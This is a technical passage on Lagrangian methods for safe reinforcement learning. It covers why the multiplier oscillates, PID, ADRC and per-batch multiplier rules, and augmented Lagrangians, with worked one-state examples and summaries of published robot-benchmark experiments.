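λ peaks around update 16, when the cost has just returned to the limit. It cannot peak earlier, because it keeps rising as long as the cost is above 0.4. λ therefore trails the cost by a quarter of a cycle, and the penalty is at its largest when the violation is already gone. Stooke and colleagues found the same quarter-cycle lag when they trained a simulated four-legged robot to press buttons. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise traces the alternation between violations and overly cautious policies to a multiplier that lags behind the policy.

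With simultaneous updates, the swing also grows. Each update multiplies the distance from the solution by √1.01, or about 1.005, so the swing doubles in about 139 updates. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) prove this growth rate for the same kind of problem in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*. As Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019) explain in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, the swing grows because the continuous motion follows a circle around the solution, while each simultaneous step moves along the tangent and ends outside the circle.

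Alternating updates stay bounded. Bailey and colleagues show that they preserve a quantity much like the energy of a pendulum, which in the example is

(p − 0.4)²/η_θ + (λ − 1)²/η_λ − (p − 0.4)(λ − 1).

Alternating the updates keeps (p, λ) on a fixed ellipse as long as √(η_θη_λ) is below 2. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) points out that alternation requires no extra computation in Lagrangian methods. A new λ only changes the weight on the cost, so the algorithm doesn't have to measure anything again.

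The alternating policies never settle at the solution, p = 0.4, but their average over a full cycle equals it. Gidel and colleagues prove that the running average of alternating updates approaches the solution, at a distance proportional to 1/t after t updates. The average of simultaneous updates diverges because the swings grow faster than averaging can cancel them. These results assume unbounded variables. In *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*, Nan and Iyengar (2025) obtain the 1/t rate for alternating updates with bounded variables, provided that some solution lies strictly inside the bounds and the step size is small.

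In the example, the bounds limit the swings but do not end them. If a large swing drives p to 0, p stays there until λ falls to 1, and a smaller cycle starts from there. The largest cycle that fits within the bounds takes p from 0 to about 0.8 and λ from about 0.6 to 1.4. Simultaneous updates spiral outwards until p hits the bound, then keep cycling at roughly this size.

A little curvature in the reward would damp the oscillation quickly. If the reward were p − ½(p − 0.4)², the solution would be the same but A would equal 1. The swing would then shrink by about 5% per update and be almost gone after one cycle. Expected reward in the example is always linear in p, so this curvature would have to come from an added term, such as a bonus for choosing actions more randomly.

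Updating the multiplier more slowly, as many convergence proofs require, does not by itself stop the cycling. The swing in p is √(η_θ/η_λ) times as large as the swing in λ. If η_θ stays at 0.1 and η_λ is 600 times smaller, the ratio in the RCPO experiments, a cycle that takes p from 0 to 0.8 moves λ only between 0.98 and 1.02 and lasts about 1,500 updates. Training would appear to have converged on a plot of λ, while the policy was still alternating between exceeding the limit and giving up reward.

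### Early overshoot and slow recovery

Training curves also show an overshoot at the start, which has a different cause. λ usually begins at or near zero, and only violations can raise it. Raising it from 0 to λ* therefore takes violations that sum to at least λ*/η_λ across updates. In the example with η_λ = 0.1, that is 10 units, or about 17 updates at p = 1. Damping does not remove this requirement. A larger η_λ or a starting value closer to λ* reduces it, but nobody knows λ* in advance.

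If training starts at p = 0.4 and λ = 0, with alternating updates, the bounds in place and both step sizes at 0.1, p reaches 1 by update 7 and stays there until λ passes 1 at update 20. The cost stays above the limit through update 35, when λ peaks at 1.6.

λ is now 60% above its optimal value, and it can only fall while the cost is below the limit. The policy has to be too cautious for a while so that λ can unwind. In the example p drops to 0 at update 43 and stays there for about a dozen updates.

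Recovery takes much longer under a strict limit. In *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (2021), Peng, Duan and colleagues consider a requirement that the agent stay safe with probability 99.9%, which limits the probability of an unsafe run to d = 0.001. A completely unsafe policy adds 0.999 to the accumulated violation at each update, while a perfectly safe one subtracts only 0.001, so it takes 999 perfectly safe updates to undo one completely unsafe update. Peng and colleagues warn that starting far from safe can keep the policy overly conservative for a long time.

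If λ could be negative, the opposite problem would occur. Centorrino, Hoteit and colleagues (2026), in *SPPID*, note that a pure running total of violations falls without bound while the cost is below its limit, which control engineers call integrator windup. If the cost later rose above the limit, the total would have to climb back to zero before any penalty applied.

Resetting λ to zero as soon as the policy is within the limit, a rule known as dual restarts, may reduce excess caution. Sohrabi and colleagues object that the rule depends on knowing exactly whether the constraint holds. A noisy estimate or a brief dip below the limit can trigger a reset when the solution still requires a positive multiplier. In the example, a reset at p = 0.39 would repeat the whole initial overshoot.

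### The best multiplier for a fixed policy

A reset to zero is the exact best response to a policy below the limit, in the sense that it minimises the Lagrangian for that policy. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write out the full response. If the policy's cost is c, the only part of the Lagrangian that depends on λ is λ(d − c). On the interval from 0 to a cap λ_max, its minimiser is

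- 0 if c < d,
- any value in the interval if c = d,
- λ_max if c > d.

The best multiplier jumps from 0 to λ_max as the cost crosses the limit. In the example, it is 0 at p = 0.39 and λ_max at p = 0.41. If λ_max is above 1, an algorithm that alternated between the exact best policy and the exact best multiplier would therefore cycle forever, going from p = 1 to λ = λ_max, then to p = 0, then to λ = 0, and back to p = 1.

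Yu and colleagues distinguish this jump from the oscillation of gradient updates. The jump occurs even when the policy is fixed, because the Lagrangian is linear in λ. Gradient updates move λ gradually, but they oscillate because the policy and the multiplier keep responding to each other.

Very large multiplier steps, however, come close to the jump. Stooke and colleagues found that as they raised the multiplier's step size, cost oscillations became smaller and faster and eventually disappeared. The formulas for the example likewise give a shorter cycle and a smaller swing in cost when η_λ is larger. But at a step size of 0.1, a hundred times their moderate setting, the weight on cost swung rapidly between its extremes and the agent earned less reward.

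### Limits near the ends of the cost range

Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) argue informally in *ReLOAD* that limits close to the lowest or highest possible cost cause little cycling. Suppose the cost always lies between 0 and B. If d = 0, the violation is never negative, so λ never falls and the policy keeps shifting towards low cost. If d = B, the violation is never positive, so λ drops to zero and the policy maximises reward. Neither case produces cycling, which requires a limit that the cost can go well above and well below.

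In the one-state example with equal step sizes, a cycle that starts from p = 0 raises the cost to about 2d, as far above the limit as it started below. At d = 0.01, the cost then stays between 0 and about 0.02, a swing too small to matter in most tasks. But λ falls by at most 0.001 per update, so after the initial overshoot the policy would stay at p = 0 for about 1,000 updates, compared with a dozen at d = 0.4. A very strict limit therefore avoids large cycles but greatly worsens the slow recovery that Peng and colleagues describe.

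Moskovitz and colleagues found that one set of benchmark experiments, on the Real-World RL Suite, used extreme limits chosen to avoid oscillations. Good results in those experiments are therefore weak evidence that a method can handle intermediate limits.

Their tests included a two-state problem, nearly the same as the one-state example, in which the reward equals the cost and the limit is half the maximum. The standard method kept oscillating, although its average converged. They also trained a simulated walker to walk while keeping its height below a threshold. In a single run, it alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground. The average over several runs looked stable because runs at different points in their cycles cancel out. A smooth learning curve averaged over random seeds is therefore weak evidence that any single run has settled.

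### Neural policies, noisy costs and several constraints

Reward and cost do have curvature in the parameters of a neural network, but it can be positive or negative. The two-room example shows this with only two parameters. Its cost, p1 × p2, has curvature +1 when the two probabilities rise together and −1 when one rises as the other falls. The cost term therefore damps motion when the probabilities move together and amplifies it when they move in opposite directions.

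A non-linear policy does not necessarily stop the cycling either. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) studies "hidden bilinear" games, in which each player controls a strategy through a smooth non-linear function. From suitable starting points, the continuous-time motion still cycles without damping, like an ideal pendulum. The one-state example becomes such a game when p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Near the solution, a small change in θ moves p by 0.24 times as much, so with step sizes of 0.1 the cycle lengthens from 63 to about 262 updates but does not die out.

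The paper also finds that the updates can stop at points that are not solutions, because the non-linear functions are flat there. Similarly, the gradient in the example almost vanishes when p is close to 0 or 1, so the policy can stay near an extreme for a long time while λ keeps moving away from λ*.

Updating the multiplier with a standard neural network optimizer does not stop the oscillation. Sohrabi and colleagues tuned a range of popular optimizers on a constrained classification problem, and all of them oscillated and failed to reach the optimal multipliers, while their own controller-based update converged.

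Noise in the measured cost adds to the swings because, without damping, the effect of each error persists. If each batch has ten episodes, the variance of the cost estimate is 0.024 near p = 0.4. With η_λ = 0.1, each update then adds about 0.00024 to the expected squared distance from the solution. Ignoring the bounds, a run that started at the solution would typically be about 0.5 away after 1,000 updates.

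Noise can make a method diverge even if it converges with exact gradients. The extragradient method takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient for the real step. *Reducing Noise in GAN Training with Variance Reduced Extragradient* (2019) constructs a game that this method solves with exact gradients, but with sampled gradients it moves away from the solution at an exponential rate. A fix that works on a noiseless example may therefore fail with sampled costs.

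With several constraints, the multipliers also affect each other through the policy. In the bilinear case, a matrix B describes how strongly each multiplier acts on each policy parameter. Each non-zero singular value σ of B measures the strength of one such link and produces its own cycle, with a frequency of about σ√(η_θη_λ). Simultaneous updates diverge at any step size. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) shows that alternating updates with a common step size η stay bounded if η is at most 2/σ_max(B), where σ_max(B) is the largest singular value. One strongly coupled constraint can therefore force small steps on all the others.

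Repeating the limit in the one-state example, with a separate multiplier for each copy, raises σ from 1 to √2 and shortens the cycle from 63 to 44 updates, even though the second copy is redundant. Both multipliers receive the same updates, so the difference between them stays at its starting value as long as neither reaches zero.

Platt and Barr show that if the constraints contradict each other, the method reaches a compromise between them while the multipliers go to infinity. Suppose the one-state policy must choose A at most 40% of the time and also at least 50% of the time. The two violations, p − 0.4 and 0.5 − p, always add up to 0.1. With η_λ = 0.1 and no cap on the multipliers, their sum therefore grows by at least 0.01 per update, while p circles around 0.45.

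## Feedback controllers and other rules for setting the multiplier

A feedback controller measures a quantity, compares it with a target and uses the difference to set an input, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature and its heating. In Lagrangian training, the measured quantity is the policy's cost, the target is the limit d, and the input is the multiplier λ. As long as λ stays above zero, the usual dual update gives

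λ_k = λ_0 + η_λ × (sum of all violations so far).

Integral control sets an input in proportion to the accumulated error, as the multiplier update does with gain K_I = η_λ. Stooke and colleagues pointed this out in 2020 and noted that a quarter-cycle lag is typical of badly tuned integral controllers. They proposed PID control, a standard industrial method that adds a proportional term for the current error and a derivative term for its recent trend.

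Peng and colleagues observe that the quadratic penalty method is proportional control, λ = K_P × max(0, J_c − d), where λ depends only on the current violation. Proportional control alone leaves a permanent error. In the one-state example, the policy stops changing only when λ = 1, so the cost settles 1/K_P above the limit, or 0.1 above it if K_P = 10. Adding an integral term removes this error because the term keeps growing as long as any violation remains.

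### The PID rule

The rule starts with the accumulated violation I and the previous cost J_prev both set to zero. At each iteration, it takes the measured cost J_c and computes the following.

1. Δ = J_c − d, the current violation.
2. ∂ = max(0, J_c − J_prev), the recent rise in cost. A fall counts as zero, so this term resists increases without slowing decreases.
3. I = max(0, I + Δ), the accumulated violation. The floor at zero stops a long safe period from building up a negative total.
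4. λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).
5. J_prev = J_c, ready for the next iteration.

With K_P = K_D = 0, this is the usual dual update.

Suppose K_P = 1, K_I = 0.1 and K_D = 1 in the one-state example, I is 9, and the cost has just risen from 0.5 to 0.6. Then Δ = 0.2, ∂ = 0.1 and I = 9.2, so λ = 0.2 + 0.92 + 0.1 = 1.22. If the cost falls back to 0.5 at the next iteration, λ = 0.1 + 0.93 + 0 = 1.03. The integral part still rises, because the cost is still above the limit, but λ as a whole falls with the cost.

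### How the proportional term adds friction

The oscillator equation of Platt and Barr shows why this helps. Write g = J_c − d and measure time so that the policy's step size is 1, as before. With a proportional term, the multiplier changes at the rate

λ̇ = αg + K_P ġ, where α = K_I/η_θ and ġ = ∇J_cᵀθ̇.

Differentiating the policy update θ̇ = ∇J_r − λ∇J_c gives θ̈ = −Aθ̇ − λ̇∇J_c. Substituting λ̇ gives

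θ̈ + (A + K_P ∇J_c∇J_cᵀ)θ̇ + αg∇J_c = 0.

The only change is the extra term in the damping matrix. For motion in any direction v, it contributes K_P(∇J_cᵀv)², which is never negative, so it can only add damping. It slows only motion that changes the cost. A quadratic penalty on violations adds the same damping, so PI control is closely related to the augmented Lagrangian.

In the one-state example A is zero and the cost has slope 1, so the equation becomes

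p̈ + K_P ṗ + (η_λ/η_θ)(p − 0.4) = 0.

Trying solutions of the form e^(st) gives s² + K_P s + η_λ/η_θ = 0. The roots are complex, meaning that the policy oscillates, when K_P² is below 4η_λ/η_θ. The smallest gain that prevents oscillation, known as critical damping, is therefore

K_P = 2√(η_λ/η_θ),

or 2 when the step sizes are equal. With both step sizes at 0.1, start at p = 0.5 with K_I I = 1. Under the usual update, p was back at 0.5 after 63 updates. With K_P = 2, it drops below the limit at the ninth update, reaches a low of 0.386, and is within 0.001 of the limit by update 63.

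The initial overshoot also shrinks but does not disappear. Starting from p = 0.4 and λ = 0, the usual update took p to 1 and then down to 0. With K_P = 2, p peaks at 0.775 and returns to the limit without going below it. The violations still add up to 10, because the proportional term vanishes at the limit, so K_I I alone must equal λ* = 1. Under the usual update, they had added up to 16 by the time λ peaked. The damped return is slow, taking 67 updates to come within 0.01 of the limit. A faster return requires a larger K_I and a larger K_P to match.

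The critical gain also depends on how strongly the policy's parameters affect the cost. If p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the cost has slope 0.24 in θ near the solution, and critical damping with equal step sizes requires K_P = 2/0.24, or about 8.3. In a neural network this slope changes during training, so no single K_P gives critical damping throughout.

Noise limits how large K_P can be. With ten episodes per batch, the measured cost in the example has a standard deviation of about 0.15. At K_P = 2, this noise alone moves λ by about 0.3, compared with 0.015 through an integral gain of 0.1. Stooke and colleagues therefore smooth the proportional term with a running average that keeps 95% of its old value at each iteration, and measure the rise in cost over 15 iterations instead of one. Smoothing delays the response, which weakens the damping. A 95% average leaves only about 23% of the damping for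 a cycle of 63 updates, and more for slower cycles.

The derivative term works differently. If it counted falls as well as rises, a derivative and an integral term without a proportional one would give, in the example,

(1 + η_θ K_D)p̈ + (η_λ/η_θ)(p − 0.4) = 0.

Increasing K_D adds mass to the oscillator, which slows the cycle without damping it. If the derivative term counts only increases in cost, it slows only the half of the cycle in which cost rises. The term is therefore useful for restraining a rapid climb in cost, but it cannot replace the proportional term.

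This analysis treats the constraint as an equality and the updates as continuous. Stooke and colleagues leave a more rigorous analysis of the new terms to future work, so they have no convergence proof for the neural version. The rule also requires tuning K_P, K_D and the smoothing, and they chose the gains by hand.

### The Safety Gym experiments

Stooke and colleagues built the rule into PPO and tested it on robots of increasing difficulty. A simple point robot had to reach goals with a cost limit of 25 per episode, and a car had to press buttons with a limit of 50. Doggo, a four-legged robot with 12 joints, had a limit of 50 in a goal task and 200 in a button task. They varied K_I over several orders of magnitude, with K_P at 0, 0.25 or 1, and averaged four runs per setting. To measure safety during training, they added up the violations of all the policies along the way:

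Σ_k max(0, J_c(π_k) − d).

This sum ignores periods of excessive caution, so they plotted it against the final return.

In all four tasks, proportional control reduced the summed violation at every K_I below 0.1. Above that, the integral term dominated and K_P made little difference. In Doggo's goal task, proportional control reduced most oscillations to the level of the noise once K_I exceeded 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high up to 0.1. Some settings with proportional control achieved a combination of high return and low violation that no setting of the usual update matched. Proportional control also made the range of workable K_I much wider, which matters in practice because nobody knows the right value beforehand.

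A large integral gain also removes the oscillation, but it lowers reward because it makes the weight on cost, λ/(1 + λ), swing between its extremes. The policy learns almost nothing about reward while this weight is near 1, and the next swing may undo what it learns while the weight is near 0. In Doggo's button task, K_I = 0.001 with a proportional term kept the weight fairly steady despite the noise, so the agent could learn about reward at every iteration.

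The derivative term removed the cost overshoot in Doggo's button task, with and without proportional control, and slowed the cost's approach to the limit. Two other tests raised the limit partway through training, from 10 to 35 for the point robot and from 50 to 100 for the car. The derivative term made the cost climb more gradually to its new level, as an oscillator with more mass would.

These results are strong for such a small change to the algorithm, but they come from only four tasks with hand-picked gains. Rescaling the cost gradient to match the reward gradient made one set of gains work across reward scales. However, a later comparison by Spoor and colleagues (2025) found mixed results for PI control.

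### Pausing the integral term

Proportional control does little about an integral term that has already grown too large. This caused the slow recovery that Peng and colleagues describe under their requirement of 99.9% safety. Their fix, separated proportional-integral control, slows or stops the accumulation when the violation is large:

I ← max(0, I + K_S Δ), λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I).

In the simulation, K_S is 0 when Δ is above 0.2, 0.3 when Δ is between 0.05 and 0.2, and 1 otherwise. A completely unsafe policy therefore adds nothing to I, and the proportional term has to bring the policy back towards the limit.

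In the one-state example, the policy can get stuck while still violating the constraint. If it starts at p = 1 with I = 0 and K_P = 2, only the proportional term acts, and the policy stops changing when 2Δ = 1, at p = 0.9. The violation is then 0.5, so the integral term never switches on and the policy stays there. To escape, K_P has to be above λ*/0.2 = 5. The method therefore fixes the slow recovery but adds a condition on K_P that can't be checked without knowing λ*.

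Peng and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that should follow another closely without coming within two metres. The car had to stay safe for 40 steps with probability 90% or 99.9%, and they ran each method five times. Proportional control alone missed both requirements at K_P = 12 and at K_P = 80, and the larger gain also caused oscillation. Integral control alone roughly met both but oscillated under the 90% requirement. The separated controller met both without periodic oscillation and earned more reward than integral control. When training started from unsafe policies under the 99.9% requirement, a PI controller without the pause became completely safe but stayed overcautious and earned little reward, while one with the pause recovered.

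The method adds two thresholds and a reduced accumulation rate to the two gains. In the 90% task, average safety stayed between 88.2% and 91.6% when K_P and K_I were each varied by a factor of 16 and the reduced rate was varied from 0.1 to 0.5. The highest K_P gave the lowest average and by far the largest spread between runs. A wheeled robot trained this way avoided a moving obstacle in five physical test scenarios, two of them with an aggressive obstacle. In all these experiments the agent learned by differentiating through a model of its environment, and most of the methods discussed so far do not have such a model. The algorithm has no convergence proof.

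### Momentum as negative friction

Sohrabi and colleagues used PI control to explain why the popular optimizers in their tests failed to settle. Their rule, νPI, smooths the violation g in the proportional term:

ξ_t = νξ_{t−1} + (1 − ν)g_t,

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + K_I g_t + K_P(ξ_t − ξ_{t−1}),

with λ kept non-negative. Setting ν = 0 gives an ordinary PI controller. In this form, λ can fall while the policy is still over the limit, provided that the violation is shrinking fast enough. With K_P = 2 and K_I = 0.1, a reduction of 5% in one update is sufficient.

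Many optimizers use momentum: they keep a fraction μ of the previous step and add it to the new one. The paper proves that momentum applied to the multiplier with step size η is νPI with ν = μ and

K_I = η/(1 − μ), K_P = −ημ/(1 − μ)².

Positive momentum is thus a negative proportional gain, which acts as negative friction in the oscillator equation. At the common setting μ = 0.9, K_P is −9 times K_I. Momentum makes λ rise faster just after the violation has begun to shrink, when λ's rise should be slowing. SafePO updates its multiplier with Adam, which has this kind of momentum and also rescales the gradient.

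Negative momentum gives a positive K_P, and earlier work on two-player games recommended it for that reason, but it cannot add much damping here. Even at μ = −1, K_P is only half of K_I, whereas critical damping in the one-state example requires K_P to be 20 times K_I when both step sizes are 0.1.

None of the experiments involve reinforcement learning. On a small classification problem with exact constraints, only runs with K_P of at least 1 found the optimal multipliers, and larger values of K_P allowed a wider range of K_I values to work. A second task required image classifiers to keep at most 30% of the weights in each layer. Plain gradient steps on the multipliers overshot, leaving layers 5 to 28 percentage points below the limit. With K_P = 8, νPI kept every layer between 1.7 points below the limit and 0.1 above it, and test accuracy rose from 84.1% to 86.2%. Raising K_P further eventually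 left the network over the limit when training stopped.

A third task, the closest of the three to reinforcement learning with its noisy costs, required a classifier to give positive predictions at equal rates across ten demographic groups. With ν = 0, the proportional term amplified the noise and the multipliers became unstable. With ν = 0.99, the multipliers settled faster than under plain gradient steps, and training accuracy was 92.4% instead of 89%. The largest violation at the end was about 1.7% for both methods. But this much smoothing would leave only 1.5% of the damping in a cycle of 63 updates, so a value of ν that suits one task can make the proportional term nearly useless in another.

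νPI adds K_P and ν to the usual step size. Sohrabi and colleagues suggest fixing a large K_P first and then trying values of K_I around a step size that works for plain gradient steps. Their theory covers the link to momentum and the damping of quadratic problems with equality constraints. It does not show that a neural policy converges.

### Estimating and cancelling a disturbance

Active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which dates from 1998, treats everything that a controller cannot model as a single unknown force. It estimates this force from recent measurements and cancels it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, applied the idea to the multiplier. Their model of training is

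ẍ = f − λ,

where x is the policy's cost and f is the combined effect of everything else, including noise and the pull of the reward. An observer keeps an estimate f̂ that moves towards f at a rate ω_o. It can do so without seeing f, because under the model f equals ẍ + λ.

The controller also replaces the fixed limit with a moving target r, which starts at the current cost and slope and glides to d. If the slope is zero at the start,

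r(t) = d + (x(0) − d)(1 + c_r t)e^(−c_r t).

In the one-state example with p = 1 at the start and c_r = 0.1 per update, the target is 0.84 after 10 updates and 0.42 after 50. The tracking error is e = x − r, and the multiplier is

λ = k₁e + k₂ė + f̂ − r̈.

Writing out f̂ gives

λ = (k₁ + ω_o k₂)e + (k₂ + ω_o)ė + ω_o k₁ ∫e − r̈.

This is a PID controller with a moving target. If the target stays at d, the last term vanishes and the only new feature is the relation between the three gains. The paper's pseudocode uses ω_o + k₁ as the derivative gain, which does not match this derivation.

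The moving target addresses the same problem as Peng and colleagues' pause. Only cost above the target accumulates, so a policy that starts unsafe but improves on schedule does not build up a large integral term. However, the schedule permits violations early in training, which may be unacceptable if the agent is learning in the real world.

Zhang and colleagues compared ADRC with the usual update and a PID controller on OmniSafe tasks with a cost limit of 25. The table shows their PPO results, averaged over five seeds. The first number is the percentage of training episodes over the limit, and the second is the average cost during training.

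| Task | Usual update | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | 90%, 84 | 85%, 69 | 50%, 34 |
| CarCircle | 47%, 34 | 53%, 31 | 21%, 19 |
| RacecarGoal | 81%, 54 | 72%, 49 | 47%, 30 |
| RacecarPush | 58%, 36 | 71%, 50 | 47%, 29 |

ADRC had the fewest violations in every row, but its average cost still exceeded the limit in three of the four tasks. The PID controller did worse than the usual update on RacecarPush. The PID controller used the same gains everywhere, while ADRC adjusts ω_o during training, so the comparison favours ADRC. Some results for other learning algorithms appear under two different tasks in the paper's tables, so the PPO results are safer to rely on.

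Part of the gain in safety comes from more cautious policies. On Hopper, a one-legged robot with a speed limit, switching from PID to ADRC with PPO reduced violations from 40% to 17%, but reward also fell from 1,366 to 1,156, and ADRC's average cost was 17, well below the limit. An ablation on RacecarGoal suggests that the moving target and the automatic choice of ω_o both matter. Violations were 33% for the full method, 65% without the moving target and 54% without the automatic choice of ω_o.

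The user still has to choose k₁, k₂ and c_r. Every value tested on RacecarGoal beat the PID baseline, but with PPO, violations rose from 33% to 63% as c_r increased from 0.1 to 0.25, and from 20% to 70% as k₁ increased from 0.01 to 1.

The proof covers only the model ẍ = f − λ. If f changes at a rate of at most L_f, the tracking error eventually stays within a constant times L_f/ω_o. Real policy updates need not follow this model. In the one-state example with plain gradient steps, λ sets the speed of p, not its acceleration. The main experiments also used k₁ = 0.1 and k₂ = 0.01, for which the model's own error equation,

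ë + k₂ė + k₁e = f − f̂,

describes an oscillator with hardly any friction, whose swings shrink by about 10% per cycle. Critical damping would take k₂ = 0.63. The good results therefore need some other explanation than the one the theory offers.

### Solving for the multiplier on each batch

All the rules so far carry the multiplier's history forward in an accumulated total. Structural Dual Adaptation (SDLA), which Yu and colleagues published in November 2026, computes λ afresh from each batch of runs. To smooth out the jump that the exact best response makes at the limit, it minimises a different function over λ between 0 and the cap λ_max:

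T log E[ e^((R − λC)/T) ] + λ(d − J_c) + λ²/(2β).

Here R and C are the total reward and cost of a single run, the expectation is over runs of the current policy, and T and β are positive constants. The quadratic term gives the function a single minimum, which the algorithm finds by repeatedly narrowing an interval, so λ needs no step size. When λ_max = 10, fifteen rounds locate the minimum to within about 0.02. On the Ant robot, this search made training about 1.5% slower.

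Setting the derivative to zero shows how λ responds. Between its bounds,

λ = β(J_c + m(λ) − d),

where m(λ) is a weighted average cost in which each run has weight e^((R − λC)/T). Runs with a high penalised reward count for more. The multiplier is positive exactly when

J_c + m(0) > d,

which can happen well before the policy breaks the limit. If all runs have the same cost, λ becomes positive at half the limit. In the one-state example with T = 1, it does so at about p = 0.12, because the rewarding runs are also the costly ones.

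Without an accumulated total, the oscillation disappears. In the example with β = 2.5 and T = 1, each policy step of size 0.1 near p = 0.4 shrinks the distance to the solution by about 31%, without overshooting. The drawback is the permanent error of proportional control. The policy settles where λ = 1 and all runs have equal weight, so p = 0.2 + 1/(2β). This equals 0.4 only when β = 2.5. At β = 10 the policy stays further below the limit than necessary, with p = 0.25, and at β = 1 it breaks the limit, with p = 0.7. At β = 0.1, the default in the experiments, λ can never exceed 0.16 in this example, which is too small to enforce the constraint. The right β depends on the scale of the rewards and costs. Yu and colleagues prove that the method reaches the optimum if β = λ*/m(λ*), with m taken at the optimal policy, but setting β this way again requires knowing λ*.

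Their convergence proof is for policies stored as a table, with an entropy bonus of weight τ and every state possible as a starting state. It requires a small-gain condition,

β L_c(L_c + L_m)/(τρ_min) < 1,

where L_c and L_m bound how fast J_c and m change with the policy, and ρ_min is the probability of the least likely starting state. One factor, L_c/(τρ_min), bounds how far the best policy moves per unit of λ. The other, β(L_c + L_m), bounds how far λ moves per unit of change in the policy. If their product is below 1, any disturbance shrinks each time it passes through both.

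The constants in the proof are extremely large. With γ = 0.99, rewards and costs of up to 1 per step, T = 1 and λ_max = 10, the bound on L_m contains the factor e^1100, so the proof holds only for values of β far too small to use. The proof also does not cover the neural PPO and SAC versions, which are supported only by experiments.

On speed-limited robots, SDLA controlled costs much better than PPO-Lagrangian. It was over the limit in 6.7% of training updates on Ant, compared with 38.7% for PPO-Lagrangian, and in 13.0% on Walker2d, compared with 41.7%. Its multiplier moved about ten times as much per update as PPO-Lagrangian's, so a smooth λ is not necessary for a steady cost. Acting early explains only part of the benefit, since a variant that aimed at a fixed target of half the limit was still over the limit in 24.8% of updates on Ant. These experiments had no PID baseline.

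Yu and colleagues compared SDLA with PID on six tasks from HASARD, a benchmark of first-person video tasks, at three difficulty levels. SDLA was the only method whose average cost was within the limit in all 18 settings, and in each it earned the most reward of any method within the limit. The PID controller exceeded the limit in nine settings, but never by more than 5%. The two methods differed more in reward. In the easiest version of Armament Burden, SDLA earned 19.5 at a cost of 12.8, while PID earned 9.0 at a cost of 49.8, just under the limit of 50.

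SDLA even earned more there than unconstrained PPO, which scored 9.7, and at the second level it earned 14.2 against PPO's 4.2. A constraint cannot raise the best possible reward, so the unconstrained agents must have been far from their optimum. SDLA may have helped the agent explore. Differences in training could also explain some of the gap, since the baselines were archived runs, nearly always three per setting, while SDLA had five new ones.

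## Augmented Lagrangians and quadratic penalties

Controllers steady the cost by changing how λ moves. An older approach changes the policy's objective, adding a penalty that grows with the square of the violation. With the penalty alone and no multiplier, the policy maximises

J_r(π) − (σ/2) max(0, J_c(π) − d)²,

where σ > 0 is the penalty coefficient. This amounts to proportional control with K_P = σ, so it leaves the same permanent violation: 1/σ in the one-state example, unless p reaches 1 first, and about λ*/σ in general. No finite σ removes the violation, and a very large σ makes the objective so steep that only tiny policy steps are safe.

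The augmented Lagrangian combines the quadratic penalty with a multiplier. Hestenes and Powell each proposed it in 1969 for equality constraints. *Augmented Lagrangian methods for infeasible convex optimization problems and diverging proximal-point algorithms* (2025) recounts that it was originally called the method of multipliers and that the extension to inequalities relied on a slack variable.

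### The effective multiplier

Write g = J_c − d for the violation, as before. The limit holds exactly when g + s = 0 for some s ≥ 0, where the slack s is the unused allowance. Adding a multiplier term and a quadratic penalty for this equality gives

J_r − λ(g + s) − (σ/2)(g + s)².

For a fixed policy this is a downward parabola in s with its peak at −g − λ/σ. The slack cannot be negative, so the best choice is s = max(0, −g − λ/σ), which makes g + s = max(g, −λ/σ). Substituting this removes the slack:

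L_σ(π, λ) = J_r − [max(0, λ + σg)² − λ²] / (2σ).

*One-Shot Optimization with Additional Inequality Constraints* (2026) gives the same elimination for several constraints at once. As long as λ + σg is positive, L_σ is simply J_r − λg − (σ/2)g². Its gradient is

∇L_σ = ∇J_r − max(0, λ + σ(J_c − d)) ∇J_c.

The policy step is therefore an ordinary Lagrangian step with λ replaced by an effective multiplier, max(0, λ + σ(J_c − d)). Once the cost is more than λ/σ below the limit, this multiplier is zero and the step optimizes reward alone. CAL, the off-policy method of Wu and colleagues, uses the same effective multiplier with a conservative cost estimate.

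The method of multipliers alternates between finding the policy that maximises L_σ and setting

λ ← max(0, λ + σ(J_c − d)),

an update that *The Proximal Method of Multipliers for a Class of Nonsmooth Convex Optimization* (2020) derives as a gradient step on L_σ in λ. In the one-state example with σ = 1, the best policy is p = 1.4 − λ, restricted to the range from 0 to 1.

| Round | λ | Best p | Next λ |
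|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |

The method reaches the solution in the third round and stays there, without increasing the penalty coefficient. Plain dual descent with the same step size takes λ through 0, 0.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.4, while the policy jumps between p = 1 and p = 0. When p is not at a bound, the violation is (λ* − λ)/σ instead of λ*/σ, so it vanishes as λ approaches λ*.

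### Proximal steps and exactness

The jump to λ = 1 in the second round follows from a property of the dual update. A proximal step minimises a function plus a quadratic charge for moving away from the current point. *Subspace correction as a general framework for convex optimization algorithms* (2025) proves the well-known result that the augmented Lagrangian method takes proximal steps on the dual problem. To see why, write L_σ as a minimum over a trial multiplier μ:

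L_σ(π, λ) = min over μ ≥ 0 of [ J_r − μg + (μ − λ)²/(2σ) ].

The minimiser is μ = max(0, λ + σg), the effective multiplier. Maximising over policies and swapping the order of the two operations gives

next λ = the μ ≥ 0 that minimises D(μ) + (μ − λ)²/(2σ).

The swap is valid here because reward and cost are linear in the occupancy measure. In the example, a proximal step from 0.6 would reach 1.2 if D kept falling at the same rate, but D starts rising at λ = 1, so the step stops at exactly 1. A gradient step uses only the slope at its starting point, so it overshoots the corner.

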